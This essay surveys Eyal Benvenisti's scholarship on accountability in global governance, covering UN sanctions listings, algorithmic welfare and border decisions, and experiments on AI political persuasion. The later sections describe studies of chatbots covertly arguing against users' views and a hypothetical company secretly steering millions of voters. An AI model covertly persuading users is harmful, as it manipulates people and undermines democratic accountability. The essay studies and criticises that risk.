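# Eyal Benvenisti on the law of global governance and accountable algorithmic decision-making

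## Benvenisti and the law that holds global bodies to account

Eyal Benvenisti is an Israeli international lawyer who studies the power of bodies that govern across borders, and the law that could make them answer to the people they affect. In *Upholding Democracy amid the Challenges of New Technology* (2018), an article in the *European Journal of International Law*, Benvenisti argues that the legal tools for holding these bodies to account do not suit decisions that machines make from raw data. The tools also rest on the assumption that more information serves the public, but voters now get their information from fragmented private markets that others manipulate for economic and political gain. These tools are recent, and Benvenisti had been writing about them since at least 2004.

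He taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem from 1990 and at Tel Aviv University from 2002, and joined the global faculty of New York University's law school in 2003. He later held the Whewell chair of international law at Cambridge and directed the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law there. According to Just Security's author page, *Eyal Benvenisti*, he gave a special course at the Hague Academy of International Law in 2013 and the General Course in 2024. The Jerusalem Post reported that he returned to Israel to lead Tel Aviv University's centre for applied research on risks to democracy. He is now its academic director, according to the university's profile, *Prof. Eyal Benvenisti*.

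### What global governance is

In November 2001 a committee of the United Nations Security Council added the businessman Youssef Nada to its list of people it linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The committee did not hear him before it decided. The listing obliged every state to freeze his assets and, from early 2002, to stop him at its borders. Nada lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory, and once Switzerland fully enforced the travel ban, he could not leave it. Swiss prosecutors investigated him and closed the case in 2005 because they could not substantiate the accusations, but he stayed on the list until 2009.

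No court could help him in those years. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, hears only disputes between states, and the UN has immunity from suit in national courts. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that it had no power to lift the sanctions, because Security Council resolutions bind Switzerland and only the committee, made up of the fifteen states on the Council, could take a name off the list.

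Global governance means decisions of this kind, made by international organizations, groups of states or private bodies, that bind people in many countries or shape their lives. Most are less dramatic. For instance, bank regulators from several countries agree on common standards, or a sports federation decides which athletes may enter women's events worldwide. The law of global governance is the set of rules on how such bodies may use their power and to whom they must answer. Accountability, the central term in this field, means a decision-maker's duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can question it and impose consequences, a duty the committee did not owe Nada.

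### From trust to accountability

Benvenisti's 2018 article traces the predicament he describes to the years after 1945. International lawyers then trusted international organizations almost completely, and assumed that legal discipline and judicial review were unnecessary and would even harm the organizations' work. The law they made shielded these organizations from internal and external scrutiny and placed no inherent legal obligations on them. Benvenisti writes that this is still true to some degree. According to Podchaser's summary of a later lecture, he held the International Court of Justice partly responsible because the Court, then under Western control, shared an "almost feverish enthusiasm" for the organizations and deferred to them.

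Two documents show how this worked. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN waives it. This was sensible, because an organization with offices in dozens of countries could hardly function if any local court could halt it. In its 1962 advisory opinion on *Certain Expenses*, the International Court held that the UN is presumed to act within its powers when it acts to fulfil one of its stated purposes. Those purposes include international peace and security, so the presumption covers a great deal.

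Mistrust of global bodies appeared in the legal literature only well after the end of the Cold War. By then, as Kingsbury (2020) describes in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, international institutions had been growing in number and reach since about 1990. National officials in banking regulation, pharmaceutical testing and the control of money laundering formed networks to coordinate their rules without needing a treaty. Private standard-setting also grew. Some critics worried that such bodies escaped the controls that national democracies and human rights law place on public power, while others worried that the whole arrangement was skewed against developing countries.

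From the mid-1990s, according to Benvenisti, scholars looked for the conditions under which people could trust global bodies again. They found most of them in domestic public law, which had long been used to control unelected officials. The project became known as global administrative law in the early 2000s. Much of the work was done around New York University, where Benvenisti sat on the advisory committee of the institute that published it. Kingsbury, one of the project's founders, recalls that a 2005 article defined global administrative law as the mechanisms, principles, practices and social understandings that promote the accountability of global administrative bodies. In particular, such bodies should meet adequate standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision and legality, and their decisions should be open to review.

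That definition does not mention elections. Klabbers, Lustig and colleagues (2021), in *International Law and Democracy Revisited*, observe that global administrative law was mostly framed in terms of legitimacy or accountability rather than democracy. They suggest that the vocabulary of democracy fits poorly here because it presupposes a people and a bounded political community, and neither exists beyond the state. Nobody could have voted the sanctions committee out, but one could ask it to give Nada a hearing.

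### Why Benvenisti distrusts global bodies

The case for such controls does not depend on bad motives. Benvenisti (2004), in *Public Choice and Global Administrative Law*, began with the point that no legislature can foresee every contingency, so every government must delegate to officials. Delegation brings discretion, the power to choose among lawful outcomes, and discretion, he wrote, "breeds corruption". Administrative law is meant to contain discretion by structuring how officials decide, providing for transparency and voice, and setting up review. But each of these devices gives new discretion to someone who must also be watched. Benvenisti favoured the devices, but he called this process a game of cat and mouse that goes on indefinitely.

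Ten years later, Benvenisti (2014), in *The Law of Global Governance*, argued that international organizations and other global bodies should face the constraints that the rule of law imposes at home. He meant constraints on both procedure (how a body decides) and substance (what it may decide). He also saw expectations converging on a few norms: the public should participate and be represented, and decision-makers should be impartial, independent and accountable for their decisions. As evidence, he analysed the emerging practice of courts and tribunals in cases about bodies ranging from the Security Council to informal and private standard-setters.

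In *Between Fragmentation and Democracy*, Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs (2017) examine the fragmentation of international law, which is the spread of international institutions with overlapping jurisdictions and ambiguous boundaries. They argue that fragmentation has structural effects that leave politically weaker groups unprotected. They had described the mechanism in a 2007 article, "The Empire's New Clothes". Powerful states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, and move to another forum when the current one becomes too responsive to weaker members. Weaker states then have few chances to trade support on one subject for support on another, which is how a coalition of them would normally win concessions. An institution can therefore treat everyone fairly in its own proceedings and still belong to a system that disadvantages some of them.

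Their remedy relies on courts, especially national ones. Cogan sets out the reasoning in *National Courts, Domestic Democracy, and the Evolution of International Law*, a reply to an earlier article by Benvenisti and Downs. Neither governments acting abroad nor international organizations are sufficiently monitored. If national courts review their own executives' conduct of foreign affairs, and build a coherent body of international law as they do so, they restrain the organizations too. Cogan notes the irony that the parochial interests of national courts would make the international order more stable and more democratic.

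The sanctions list is a fair test of this idea, and the results are mixed. Nada lost in the Swiss courts because the judges thought the Security Council's authority left them no discretion. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the same list, won his case in 2008. The European Union's Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation that froze his assets, as far as it concerned him, because nobody had told him the evidence or given him a hearing. The ruling could not change the UN list, but it threatened to stop one of the largest economies from applying it. Fifteen months later the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to examine petitions from people on the list. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights also ruled for Nada, but the ruling was against Switzerland and came three years after the committee had taken him off the list. Courts can therefore put pressure on a global body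 from outside if they are willing to and the body needs their country's cooperation, so judges in a poor country would have had much less influence.

Benvenisti's 2014 book spends some two dozen pages on states turning from formal intergovernmental organizations to looser arrangements. This shift matters because a rule written for an organization with a charter and a secretariat may not apply to an informal coalition. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) object that states have continued to empower existing organizations and create new ones. They accept that the trend had real examples. George W. Bush assembled "coalitions of the willing" to fight in Iraq and to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and Anne-Marie Slaughter took a senior post in the Obama State Department shortly after publishing a book praising transnational networks.

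Kingsbury's history partly supports both sides. The building of new global courts and treaty institutions nearly stopped after 2000, but China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank largely on the usual pattern. I don't think the dispute matters much for Benvenisti's remedy.

The book applies its constraints to both formal and informal bodies, so the case for these constraints holds whichever kind is growing faster. In a later lecture, Benvenisti discusses formal organizations and proposes a new direction for the law that would help them reach their stated goals.

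### The tools, and what they have in common

Global administrative law relies on four tools, and the sanctions list shows what each is for.

Transparency means that a body lets outsiders see its rules, its proceedings and the information it uses. People can then learn of a decision in time to respond, and can spot errors or favouritism. Participation gives them a say before the body decides, through a hearing if the decision concerns one person or a round of comments if it concerns a general rule. The body may learn facts it lacked (for example, that a prosecutor investigated someone and found nothing), and has to consider interests it might have overlooked.

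A duty to give reasons requires the body to connect its decision to facts and rules. This constrains the decision-maker, who must find grounds it can show to others, and gives the other side specific grounds to contest. Finally, review lets someone other than the original decision-maker check the decision and, in its stronger forms, overturn it.

The Security Council gradually adopted parts of this. From 2006, people on the list could petition a UN office without a government's sponsorship, and from 2008 the committee published summaries of its reasons for listing them. The Ombudsperson, a post created in 2009, gathers information from states, talks with the petitioner and reports to the committee. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides otherwise or a member refers the matter to the Council. This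 process gives listed people much more than Nada had in 2001, but less than a court would, because the Council still has the final say.

Adopting these procedures can also serve a global body's own interests. Kingsbury explains that a global regulator often depends on others to recognise its decisions: a court that might enforce them, a national agency, or a firm deciding whether to comply. Whether the regulator consulted, gave reasons and allowed review often strongly influences their response, and sometimes determines it. A decision can therefore have consequences without a world court. The procedures can also improve the rules and make their application more accurate and consistent, as Kingsbury illustrates with the World Trade Organization and the global anti-doping regime.

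These procedures take time and money, however, and in security matters openness may defeat the purpose of a measure. Kingsbury thinks formal participation and review may be unnecessary where a body merely aligns technical standards and it matters little who gains. The need is far greater where a programme may impose serious deprivations on individuals, as it plainly did in Nada's case.

A harsher criticism is that participation procedures most benefit those who can afford to use them. Critics connected with developing countries have long called the promise of participation illusory, because civil society groups there lack the staff and money to use the procedures and business interests badly outmatch them. Pharmaceutical companies successfully pushed for extensive procedures of this kind in the 1994 agreement on intellectual property, to protect their products and constrain governments. European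 campaigners had similar doubts during the talks on a transatlantic trade agreement, where they saw public consultation as a licence for business to lobby.

All four tools depend on two-way communication between a decision-maker and the people the decision affects, through notice, hearing, reasons and reply. *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (McGregor, 2018), a response to the 2018 article, reports that Benvenisti treats this "bidirectional communication" as a central tool of accountability. Publishing a decision achieves little if nobody can answer it, and a hearing achieves little if the official cannot understand what the person says. Reasons have to reach someone who can understand and dispute them, and a reviewer works largely from what the two sides told each other. In 2001 the committee communicated only one way, by putting a name on a list.

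Much of the criticism from developing countries does not challenge this picture, because it asks for a fairer share in the exchange. Reformers can respond by giving more notice and fuller reasons, consulting more widely, and funding groups that cannot afford to take part. That response rests on the idea "the more communication, the better", which Benvenisti identifies in his 2018 article as the founding premise of the accountability school and goes on to question.

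## Can a decision made by a machine be accountable?

In February 2020 the United States revoked the visa waiver of Eyal Weizman, director of the research group Forensic Architecture, who was due to speak at an exhibition there. The next day an officer at the US embassy in London told him that an "algorithm" had identified him as a security threat. *Virtual Borders* (Van Den Meerssche, 2021) recounts that the officer asked Weizman to help work out why by describing his past travels and encounters, and that he refused. Unlike Youssef Nada, Weizman soon had an official to talk to. But the officer gave him no reason for the decision that he could dispute, and his answers would have been used only to recalculate the algorithm's score.

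Algorithmic decision-making uses a score or category computed from data to make or support decisions about people. In *Upholding Democracy amid the Challenges of New Technology*, Benvenisti objects that raw data replace an exchange with the people affected. A machine that scores travellers uses records of their journeys, calls and payments, which the travellers have no chance to explain first.

This difference does not by itself rule out accountability. An agency could let the machine decide and then talk to people through notice, hearings and reasons, as before. Whether talking would achieve anything depends on how much the score reveals about one person and whether an official can still depart from it. Benvenisti's arguments about dignity and discretion address these two points.

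### Dignity and the group score

Algorithms of this kind find correlations, not causes. McGregor explains that their output holds for a group or population but establishes nothing about a particular member. Benvenisti calls sorting people this way a "stereotyped objectifying of human beings". He considers it directly at odds with human dignity, which he takes to mean that "the law must treat each individual as being unique".

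Suppose that 1,000 people who claim a welfare benefit share a profile, and that 80 of them cheat. The agency knows the number from past audits but does not know which 80, so its computer gives each of the 1,000 a score of 8%. The agency stops payments to everyone who scores above 5%, so all 1,000 lose their money, including the 920 who are honest.

The 8% figure is correct for the group, although each person in it either cheated or did not.

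Notice helps a little, because an honest claimant learns that the agency has stopped her payments and can respond. A hearing helps much more if the official will look at her bank statements and decide afresh whether she cheated, but it helps only the claimants who attend. If half of the 920 honest claimants attend and all who attend prove their honesty, 460 people get their money back late and the other 460 never get it back.

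Giving her reasons helps least. The true reason is that 8% of people with her profile cheat, and she cannot refute that because it describes the group rather than her. She could show that the agency put her in the wrong profile, for instance because it recorded an old address. But if she does belong in that profile, a hearing that considers only whether the computer worked properly will go against her and all 919 others.

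Better data would shrink the problem. Suppose the agency collects more information and finds that 60 of the 80 cheats fall into a subgroup of 200 people, who now score 30%, while the remaining 800 score 2.5%. The same cut-off then stops only those 200 people. It misses 20 cheats, but the number of honest people stopped falls from 920 to 140. However, those 140 are in the same position as before, and the agency has had to look more closely into the lives of all 1,000 people.

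One reply to Benvenisti is that human officials use categories too. A tax inspector may look harder at businesses that deal in cash, and the law sets a pension age regardless of each worker's fitness. An experienced caseworker who finds a claimant suspicious is also generalising from earlier claimants, perhaps with prejudices that nobody has measured. Kikarea and Menashe (2019), in *The global governance of cyberspace*, stress that people can build unconscious biases into algorithms, but they also cite Cass Sunstein's claim that algorithms could correct biases. An agency can run a formula on thousands of past cases to see whom the formula treats badly, but it can hardly test a caseworker's instinct that way.

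The reply succeeds against the broad form of the dignity claim. If treating people as members of groups were always an affront to dignity, most legislation would be one. A narrower claim survives, which is that an authority may start from a category but must remain willing to consider other information. English administrative law has a precedent for this in *British Oxygen*, decided in 1970. The government had refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25, and so paid nothing towards gas cylinders on which the company had spent more than £4 million. The House of Lords allowed the policy, provided that the ministry remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. On this view, the agency in the example could lawfully use the 8% score to decide whose claims to check, but it could not lawfully stop the payments and refuse to consider anything else.

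### Discretion and where it goes

Benvenisti writes of a duty to exercise discretion with an open mind, by which he means a willingness to listen, and he thinks algorithms distort this duty. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) write in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* that public servants use discretion to understand the situation and interpret the legislation so as to reach the most appropriate decision. For example, a claimant may have large sums passing through her account because she manages the money of a dying parent. A caseworker can see that this explains the pattern, even if no rule mentions it, but a formula that does not take it into account will give the claimant the same score as a cheat. Kikarea and Menashe report the same concern from the 2018 article, that an algorithm weighs and balances factors rigidly, in a way that does not suit every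 case.

Rigidity also has advantages. A formula cannot be bribed or favour relatives, and it gives the same answer for two people with the same records. Benvenisti had earlier warned that discretion breeds corruption, so one might expect him to welcome rigidity.

But the agency still has discretion when it uses the formula. Somebody chose which records to use, what counted as cheating in the audits, and a cut-off of 5%. This cut-off means the agency will stop up to 19 honest people for each cheat it catches. Many caseworkers used to make such judgments one at a time, often in front of the person concerned. Now a few designers and managers make them once for everybody, and may regard them as technical settings. Benvenisti's game of cat and mouse therefore continues, and the designers and managers are now the people to watch.

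### Does a human reviewer help?

A common answer is to keep a person involved. The European Union's data protection regulation sets some minimal rules for automated decisions. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* discusses claims that a right to a human decision is emerging as a human right. The value of such a right depends on what the human does, and the idea that digital rights are turning into human rights is controversial.

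Lawyers and engineers distinguish between a human "in the loop", who makes the decision and is only informed by the algorithm, and a human "on the loop", who reviews a decision the algorithm has made. McGregor doubts that either arrangement leaves discretion unchanged.

McGregor's example of a human in the loop is an official deciding whether to parole someone who was convicted of a serious crime and whom an algorithm has scored as high risk. The official may in principle disregard the score, but if the prisoner then reoffended, the official would have to explain why they went against it. An official who follows the score and keeps a harmless person in prison doesn't have to explain anything, because nobody will learn that the prisoner was harmless. She therefore expects officials to defer to algorithms more when the stakes are higher.

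When a human is on the loop, the terms of the review matter most. A reviewer may have authority only to catch clear unfairness or discrimination, not to re-examine the facts. In the benefit example, such a reviewer would find that the computer had applied the same rule to all 1,000 claimants and would approve the result.

McGregor bases all this on the incentives and powers of officials, without measurements, but Michigan's experience provides some. Between 2013 and 2015 the state used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The agency later reviewed the fraud findings and reversed 85% of the about 40,000 made by the computer alone, and 44% of the about 22,600 in which staff had some part. The comparison is rough, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Findings that involved staff were wrong far less often, but staff still helped to accuse thousands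 of people wrongly.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues studied about 1,900 cases in which a judge had to set bail conditions for people after arrest. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge received a risk assessment computed from the person's age and record. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In an analysis published in 2025, the team found that it did not make the decisions more accurate either, and that following the algorithm alone would have given worse results than the judge's decisions.

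The trial is evidence against a general rule that people defer to scores. It does not refute McGregor's prediction about parole, where the crime is more serious and the blame for a wrong release is greater. A judge also has secure authority and other information about the case, which a benefits clerk with a list of flagged names may lack. These differences suggest that human review can correct a machine if the reviewer has independent evidence and can disagree without suffering for it, but merely requiring human involvement does not guarantee either condition.

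### The decision to use the machine

McGregor thinks accountability should begin with the decision to bring algorithms into an organization's work at all, which she calls a governance choice. Her main objection to the debate is that it starts too late. When lawyers ask how to make an algorithm transparent or explainable and how to keep a human involved, they have already accepted that the organization will use it. People would demand a justification if a public body openly announced that its officials would no longer consider individual circumstances, but they may mistake the same change for a technical upgrade when it comes as new software.

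The UN refugee agency's use of biometric registration, which identifies people by bodily features such as fingerprints or the iris, illustrates this. McGregor takes the example from the legal scholar Fleur Johns, who compared it with two guides from the 1990s on deciding who is a refugee. The guides described a limited role for computers in a process that Johns calls "complex, creative and intensely human". Biometric registration changed the character of that process. A scan can show whether a person has registered before, but not whether she has reason to fear persecution. An agency that organizes its work around scans has decided which question comes first, and the scanner's accuracy does not make that decision accountable. Johns also warns that people may reject uses of international authority that nobody can justify in terms they recognise.

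A second case comes from policing. Critics of crime-prediction software usually focus on privacy and discrimination. McGregor adds that officers who follow instructions on a tablet may spend less time with the public and rely less on their own experience, so a force may move away from community policing without deciding to. The software may also use money that would have paid for other work. An audit of the algorithm would reveal neither effect, because both concern the police force and would occur even if the predictions were good.

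She does not oppose the technology itself. Automation in a hospital could take over routine paperwork and give staff more time with patients, restoring a way of working that most people prefer. But she notes that the same improvement might later let managers employ fewer nurses. She proposes that an organization disclose the choice before making it, consult the people it will affect, and submit it to review. At present, opportunities to challenge the choice, which she calls "points of friction", tend to come only after the organization has decided to adopt the system.

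This partly answers Benvenisti's worry that the old tools will become useless. Two-way communication is still possible with the managers who are considering buying a formula, even if it may be hopeless with the formula itself once its weights are fixed. The 1,000 claimants could not refute the 8% figure, but they could have argued about the 5% cut-off. They could also have asked why a high score should stop a payment rather than prompt a telephone call, which would have been a minor nuisance to the 920 honest people among them.

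Australia's Robodebt scheme strongly supports McGregor's argument. From 2015 the government took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. A student who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned money all year. The government then demanded repayment unless people could prove the average wrong. It sent letters, recipients could reply, and the arithmetic was simple enough for anyone to explain. The fault was that officials had decided, before the first letter went out, to treat an average as proof of a debt, which had no basis in law.

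Ng (2025), in *Combatting the Code book forum*, writes that Robodebt, MiDAS and the UK's Post Office scandal led her to ask how things went so wrong in democracies with sophisticated checks and balances. She writes that such scandals harmed hundreds of thousands of people. In all three cases, parliaments and independent courts eventually intervened. A global body that adopted a similar system would face weaker checks, and the people it harmed might have no court to go to, as Nada's case showed. None of the three scandals depended on sophisticated machine learning, so Benvenisti's concern about correlation covers only part of what can go wrong.

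One weakness of McGregor's approach is that agencies rarely adopt a system in a single decision. An agency may start with a small trial and later add data or lower the cut-off, and each step can look too minor to need a consultation. In 2019, with Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng, she extended the argument to the whole life cycle of an algorithm, from conception to deployment. They proposed international human rights law as the framework because it already defines what counts as harm and assigns duties to states and responsibilities to companies. It can also bar an authority from using an algorithm for a certain purpose at all. *Building Global Algorithmic Accountability Regimes* (Gottardo, 2021) likewise applies human rights norms and obligations across the life cycle.

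Human rights law gives a claimant more grounds to challenge a decision than administrative procedure alone. She can argue that stopping her only income on an 8% suspicion is disproportionate, even if the agency consulted widely and published its formula. But human rights law does not specify what percentage would be enough, so somebody must still make that judgment and defend it.

### Groups that nobody can see

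Benvenisti answered the commentators on his article in a short rejoinder, *Toward Algorithmic Checks and Balances* (2018). Van Den Meerssche borrows its phrase "seismic shift" to describe how global governance changes when international authorities adopt algorithmic tools. He agrees that the change is that large but regards Benvenisti's original article as an example of a "liberal proceduralist" approach, which he does not follow. He asks who gains and who loses when authorities sort people by data, and draws his evidence from borders.

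Van Den Meerssche's two cases are iBorderCtrl and Tresspass, pilot projects for the Schengen Area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. Both developed artificial intelligence to assess the risk that travellers pose. Tresspass advertised a change "from old and outdated rule based to a new risk based strategy". Travellers can find out what a rule requires, such as a valid passport and enough money for the stay, but a risk-based system derives its criteria from patterns in data and can revise them as new data arrive. Van Den Meerssche concludes that such tools change the nature of the decision, so that the authority no longer applies a known standard to a person.

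These systems are also fully part of global governance. The Security Council, which once put Nada's name on a list, obliges every state under Resolution 2396 to collect and analyse travel data, to develop watch lists or databases for screening travellers, and to share the information with other states.

Van Den Meerssche calls the resulting harm associative inequality, meaning unequal treatment that follows from a person's place in a cluster of data. He accepts that machine learning also reproduces older inequalities. But some of the new groups do not match any race, class or nationality, and they may exist only inside the system. This is a problem for discrimination law, which mostly protects people who share a recognised trait, and for McGregor's remedy. Refugees or patients can send representatives to a consultation, but travellers whom a computer has grouped by the timing of their flights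 and the way they paid cannot, because they do not know that they are a group.

The difficulty is serious, but procedure is still useful. An authority can test whom its system stops and publish the results. If the profile catches mainly migrants or single mothers, ordinary discrimination law applies. If no such trait appears, anyone might fall into the group the system selects, so the general public has a reason to care where the cut-off lies and what happens to people above it.

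The label "liberal proceduralist" also fits Benvenisti only in part. The 2018 article gives the law of global governance the further task of protecting human dignity, which could forbid some decisions however fair the procedure. His critic Van Den Meerssche is close to him on this point. Van Den Meerssche ends by claiming a "right to opacity", an idea from the Martinican philosopher Édouard Glissant, who wrote of an "irreducible singularity" in each person. Benvenisti starts from much the same idea when he demands that the law treat every individual as unique, but he uses it to ask for better law. A right to opacity would let people refuse to become legible to the system at all, as Weizman did at the embassy, although his refusal did not get him into the United States.

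## Do platforms and persuasive machines undermine democratic accountability?

Publishing whom a system stops, or consulting people before buying one, makes an authority accountable only if the public hears about it and can judge what it hears. Benvenisti doubts that today's voters can do this. In *Upholding Democracy amid the Challenges of New Technology* he calls them "voters-turned-users", who get their information from "increasingly fragmented and privatized marketplaces of ideas". The marketplace is an old metaphor in American free speech law for the idea that people will tend to recognise true opinions if all opinions compete openly. Benvenisti thinks manipulation spoils this competition, so more communication does not necessarily make anyone more accountable.

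### How more information can weaken accountability

The agency in the earlier example stopped payments to 1,000 people, of whom 80 were cheats and 920 were honest. Suppose it publishes both numbers. One voter often clicks on stories about fraud, so her feed shows reports about the 80. Another voter's feed shows reports about families among the 920 who cannot pay their rent. Both read accurate reports, but neither learns enough to judge whether the policy does more good than harm. If the minister then pays to show the fraud stories to undecided voters, the government may escape blame without concealing anything.

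Like platforms, newspapers had owners with political aims, but a newspaper's opponents could read the same front page as its supporters and reply to it. Opponents can't do this with a personal feed, because only its user sees it.

Online communication can also strengthen accountability. Each Robodebt letter in Australia went to one person, who could reply only for herself. From around the end of 2016, recipients shared their stories under the label #NotMyDebt, which let them see that many others had the same complaint and that the fault lay in the scheme. Whether more communication strengthens accountability therefore depends on who controls the channel and what they want from it.

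Benvenisti claims that voters' sources of information have fragmented, that private companies control them, and that others manipulate them for gain. This would damage accountability only if the manipulation works or the fragmentation does harm by itself. He also makes a legal claim, that the law of global governance must now protect "the very viability of the democratic state" as well as human dignity. Someone could accept all his factual claims and still think that national law should deal with these problems.

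In *Googling Democracy?*, the Italian administrative lawyer Lorenzo Casini (2018) replied to Benvenisti on the many dimensions of global administrative law and the role of the law of global governance given new technologies. He shares Benvenisti's alarm and calls disinformation probably "one of the most harmful contemporary threats against democracy". His emphasis on fake news and disinformation is narrower than Benvenisti's concern with the whole market. The difference matters for remedies because a rule against false statements would not help the two voters above, who read only true ones.

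Large platforms involve both of Casini's subjects. A company that removes a post applies its own worldwide rules to the user, but it also has to obey the laws of the countries where it operates, and those laws may conflict. Global administrative law offers a basis for asking the company to give the user reasons and a review of the decision. That would protect the user but do little for voters who never learn that the post existed.

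### Can a machine change voters' minds?

Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Democratic politics consists largely of persuasion, so only manipulation clearly conflicts with accountability. The recent experiments mostly measure persuasion, but some of their results are also relevant to manipulation.

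*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human experts. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. There were prizes of up to £1,000 for the best persuaders.

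Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, the canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

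Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. These findings support Benvenisti's doubt about "the more communication, the better" more directly than the contest with the debaters does. A citizen who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes cannot check them, but may still feel well informed.

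Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the marketplace metaphor more closely. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued for or against it. Both kinds of conversation substantially changed belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. But telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to make that case. Later corrections also reversed the damage. The truth can therefore have an advantage if whoever configures the model gives it one, so the outcome depends a good deal on the companies.

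Most of the effect on opinion fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg's team resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A voter misled in spring will therefore probably have recovered by winter, but a conversation in the last week of a campaign could still affect the vote.

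AI can change behaviour as well as opinions. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But the conversations that best change opinions are not always the ones that best change behaviour, so we can't predict how many votes would follow from a 13-point shift in opinion on a policy.

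### Getting voters into the conversation

All these participants had agreed to a conversation, but most voters have no reason to spend 14 minutes with a campaign's chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people without a dedicated conversation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

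Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The team concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open argument.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive. But a model can persuade only people who are willing to talk to it, whereas advertisements also reach people who did not seek them out. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that Americans and Britons considered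 political outreach less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when its purpose was to persuade. Britons were also less willing to take part in such outreach.

Campaigns therefore have to choose between open persuasion, which works but which people may avoid, and covert persuasion, which reaches people but hardly changes their minds. A company that runs a popular chatbot could make up for the small effect of covert persuasion by reaching many more people. Suppose that 4 million of a country's 10 million voters use the same chatbot, and that the 1-point estimate is correct. If the company covertly argued for one side with all of them, it would change 40,000 minds. A campaign that persuaded 100,000 people to have one open conversation each would change 21,000. The covert method changes more minds in this example because it reaches more people, and only someone who controls the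 chatbot can use it.

The example is limited because a view on one economic policy is not the same as a vote, and a company that did this would risk exposure. Still, the eight-week experiment is stronger evidence against the fear of persuasive campaigns than against Benvenisti's concern with private control. It also tested only one policy, and only as often as the subject came up. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might be more persuasive, or it might annoy people.

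Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the superhuman persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world. If every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology, its effects ought to be visible by now. This fairly challenges anyone who infers a lost election from a 13-point shift in an experiment. The argument is weaker for covert uses, because the evidence would be in private conversations and company records that outsiders seldom see.

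### Feeds, and the people who own them

A platform can influence politics just by choosing what people see. Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues studied this on X in 2023 and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. X offers both feeds, so the researchers did not need the company's help.

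Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party loyalties and hostility to the other party did not change significantly. The algorithm showed more conservative material and fewer posts from traditional news organisations. It also led users to follow conservative activists.

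Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following the accounts it had led them to. This may help explain why Andrew Guess and colleagues had earlier found no detectable change in political attitudes when they gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users had already spent years with the algorithm, so removing it could not show its earlier effects on them.

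The X experiment supports the claim that a private company's ranking rules can shift political opinion. It does not establish that anybody intended the shift, since an algorithm that only maximises attention might favour the same posts. It also provides little evidence about fragmentation, because it compared two feeds on one platform. To measure fragmentation, researchers would need to compare voters who share their main news sources with voters who do not.

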